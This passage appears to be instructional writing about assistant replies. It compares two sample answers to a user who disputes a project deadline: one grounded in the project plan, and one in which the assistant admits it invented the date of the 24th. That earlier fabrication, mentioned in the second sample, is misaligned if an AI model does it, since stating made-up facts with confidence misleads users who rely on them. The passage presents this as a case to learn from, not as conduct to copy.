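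> The project plan lists the 24th, and the last edit was on Tuesday, after your call. I have no record of the call, so I can't tell you what your colleague said. I've planned back from the 14th for now, because that works for either date. I'd ask your colleague which one is right.

This reply corrects her about the plan without disputing her memory. The assistant mentions the 24th only once and says where that date comes from, which might help her remember the source later. If she objects again and the assistant has found nothing new, it should leave the plan as it is and not repeat its argument.

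If the assistant has no plan and made up the date, it has less to say:

> I told you the deadline was the 24th, but I have nothing to support that date. I've planned back from the 14th, as you asked.

Nobody has tested either reply. The second doesn't help a user who really did mishear, but an assistant with no evidence could only have corrected her by luck. It would also have contradicted users who had heard correctly, with the same confidence.
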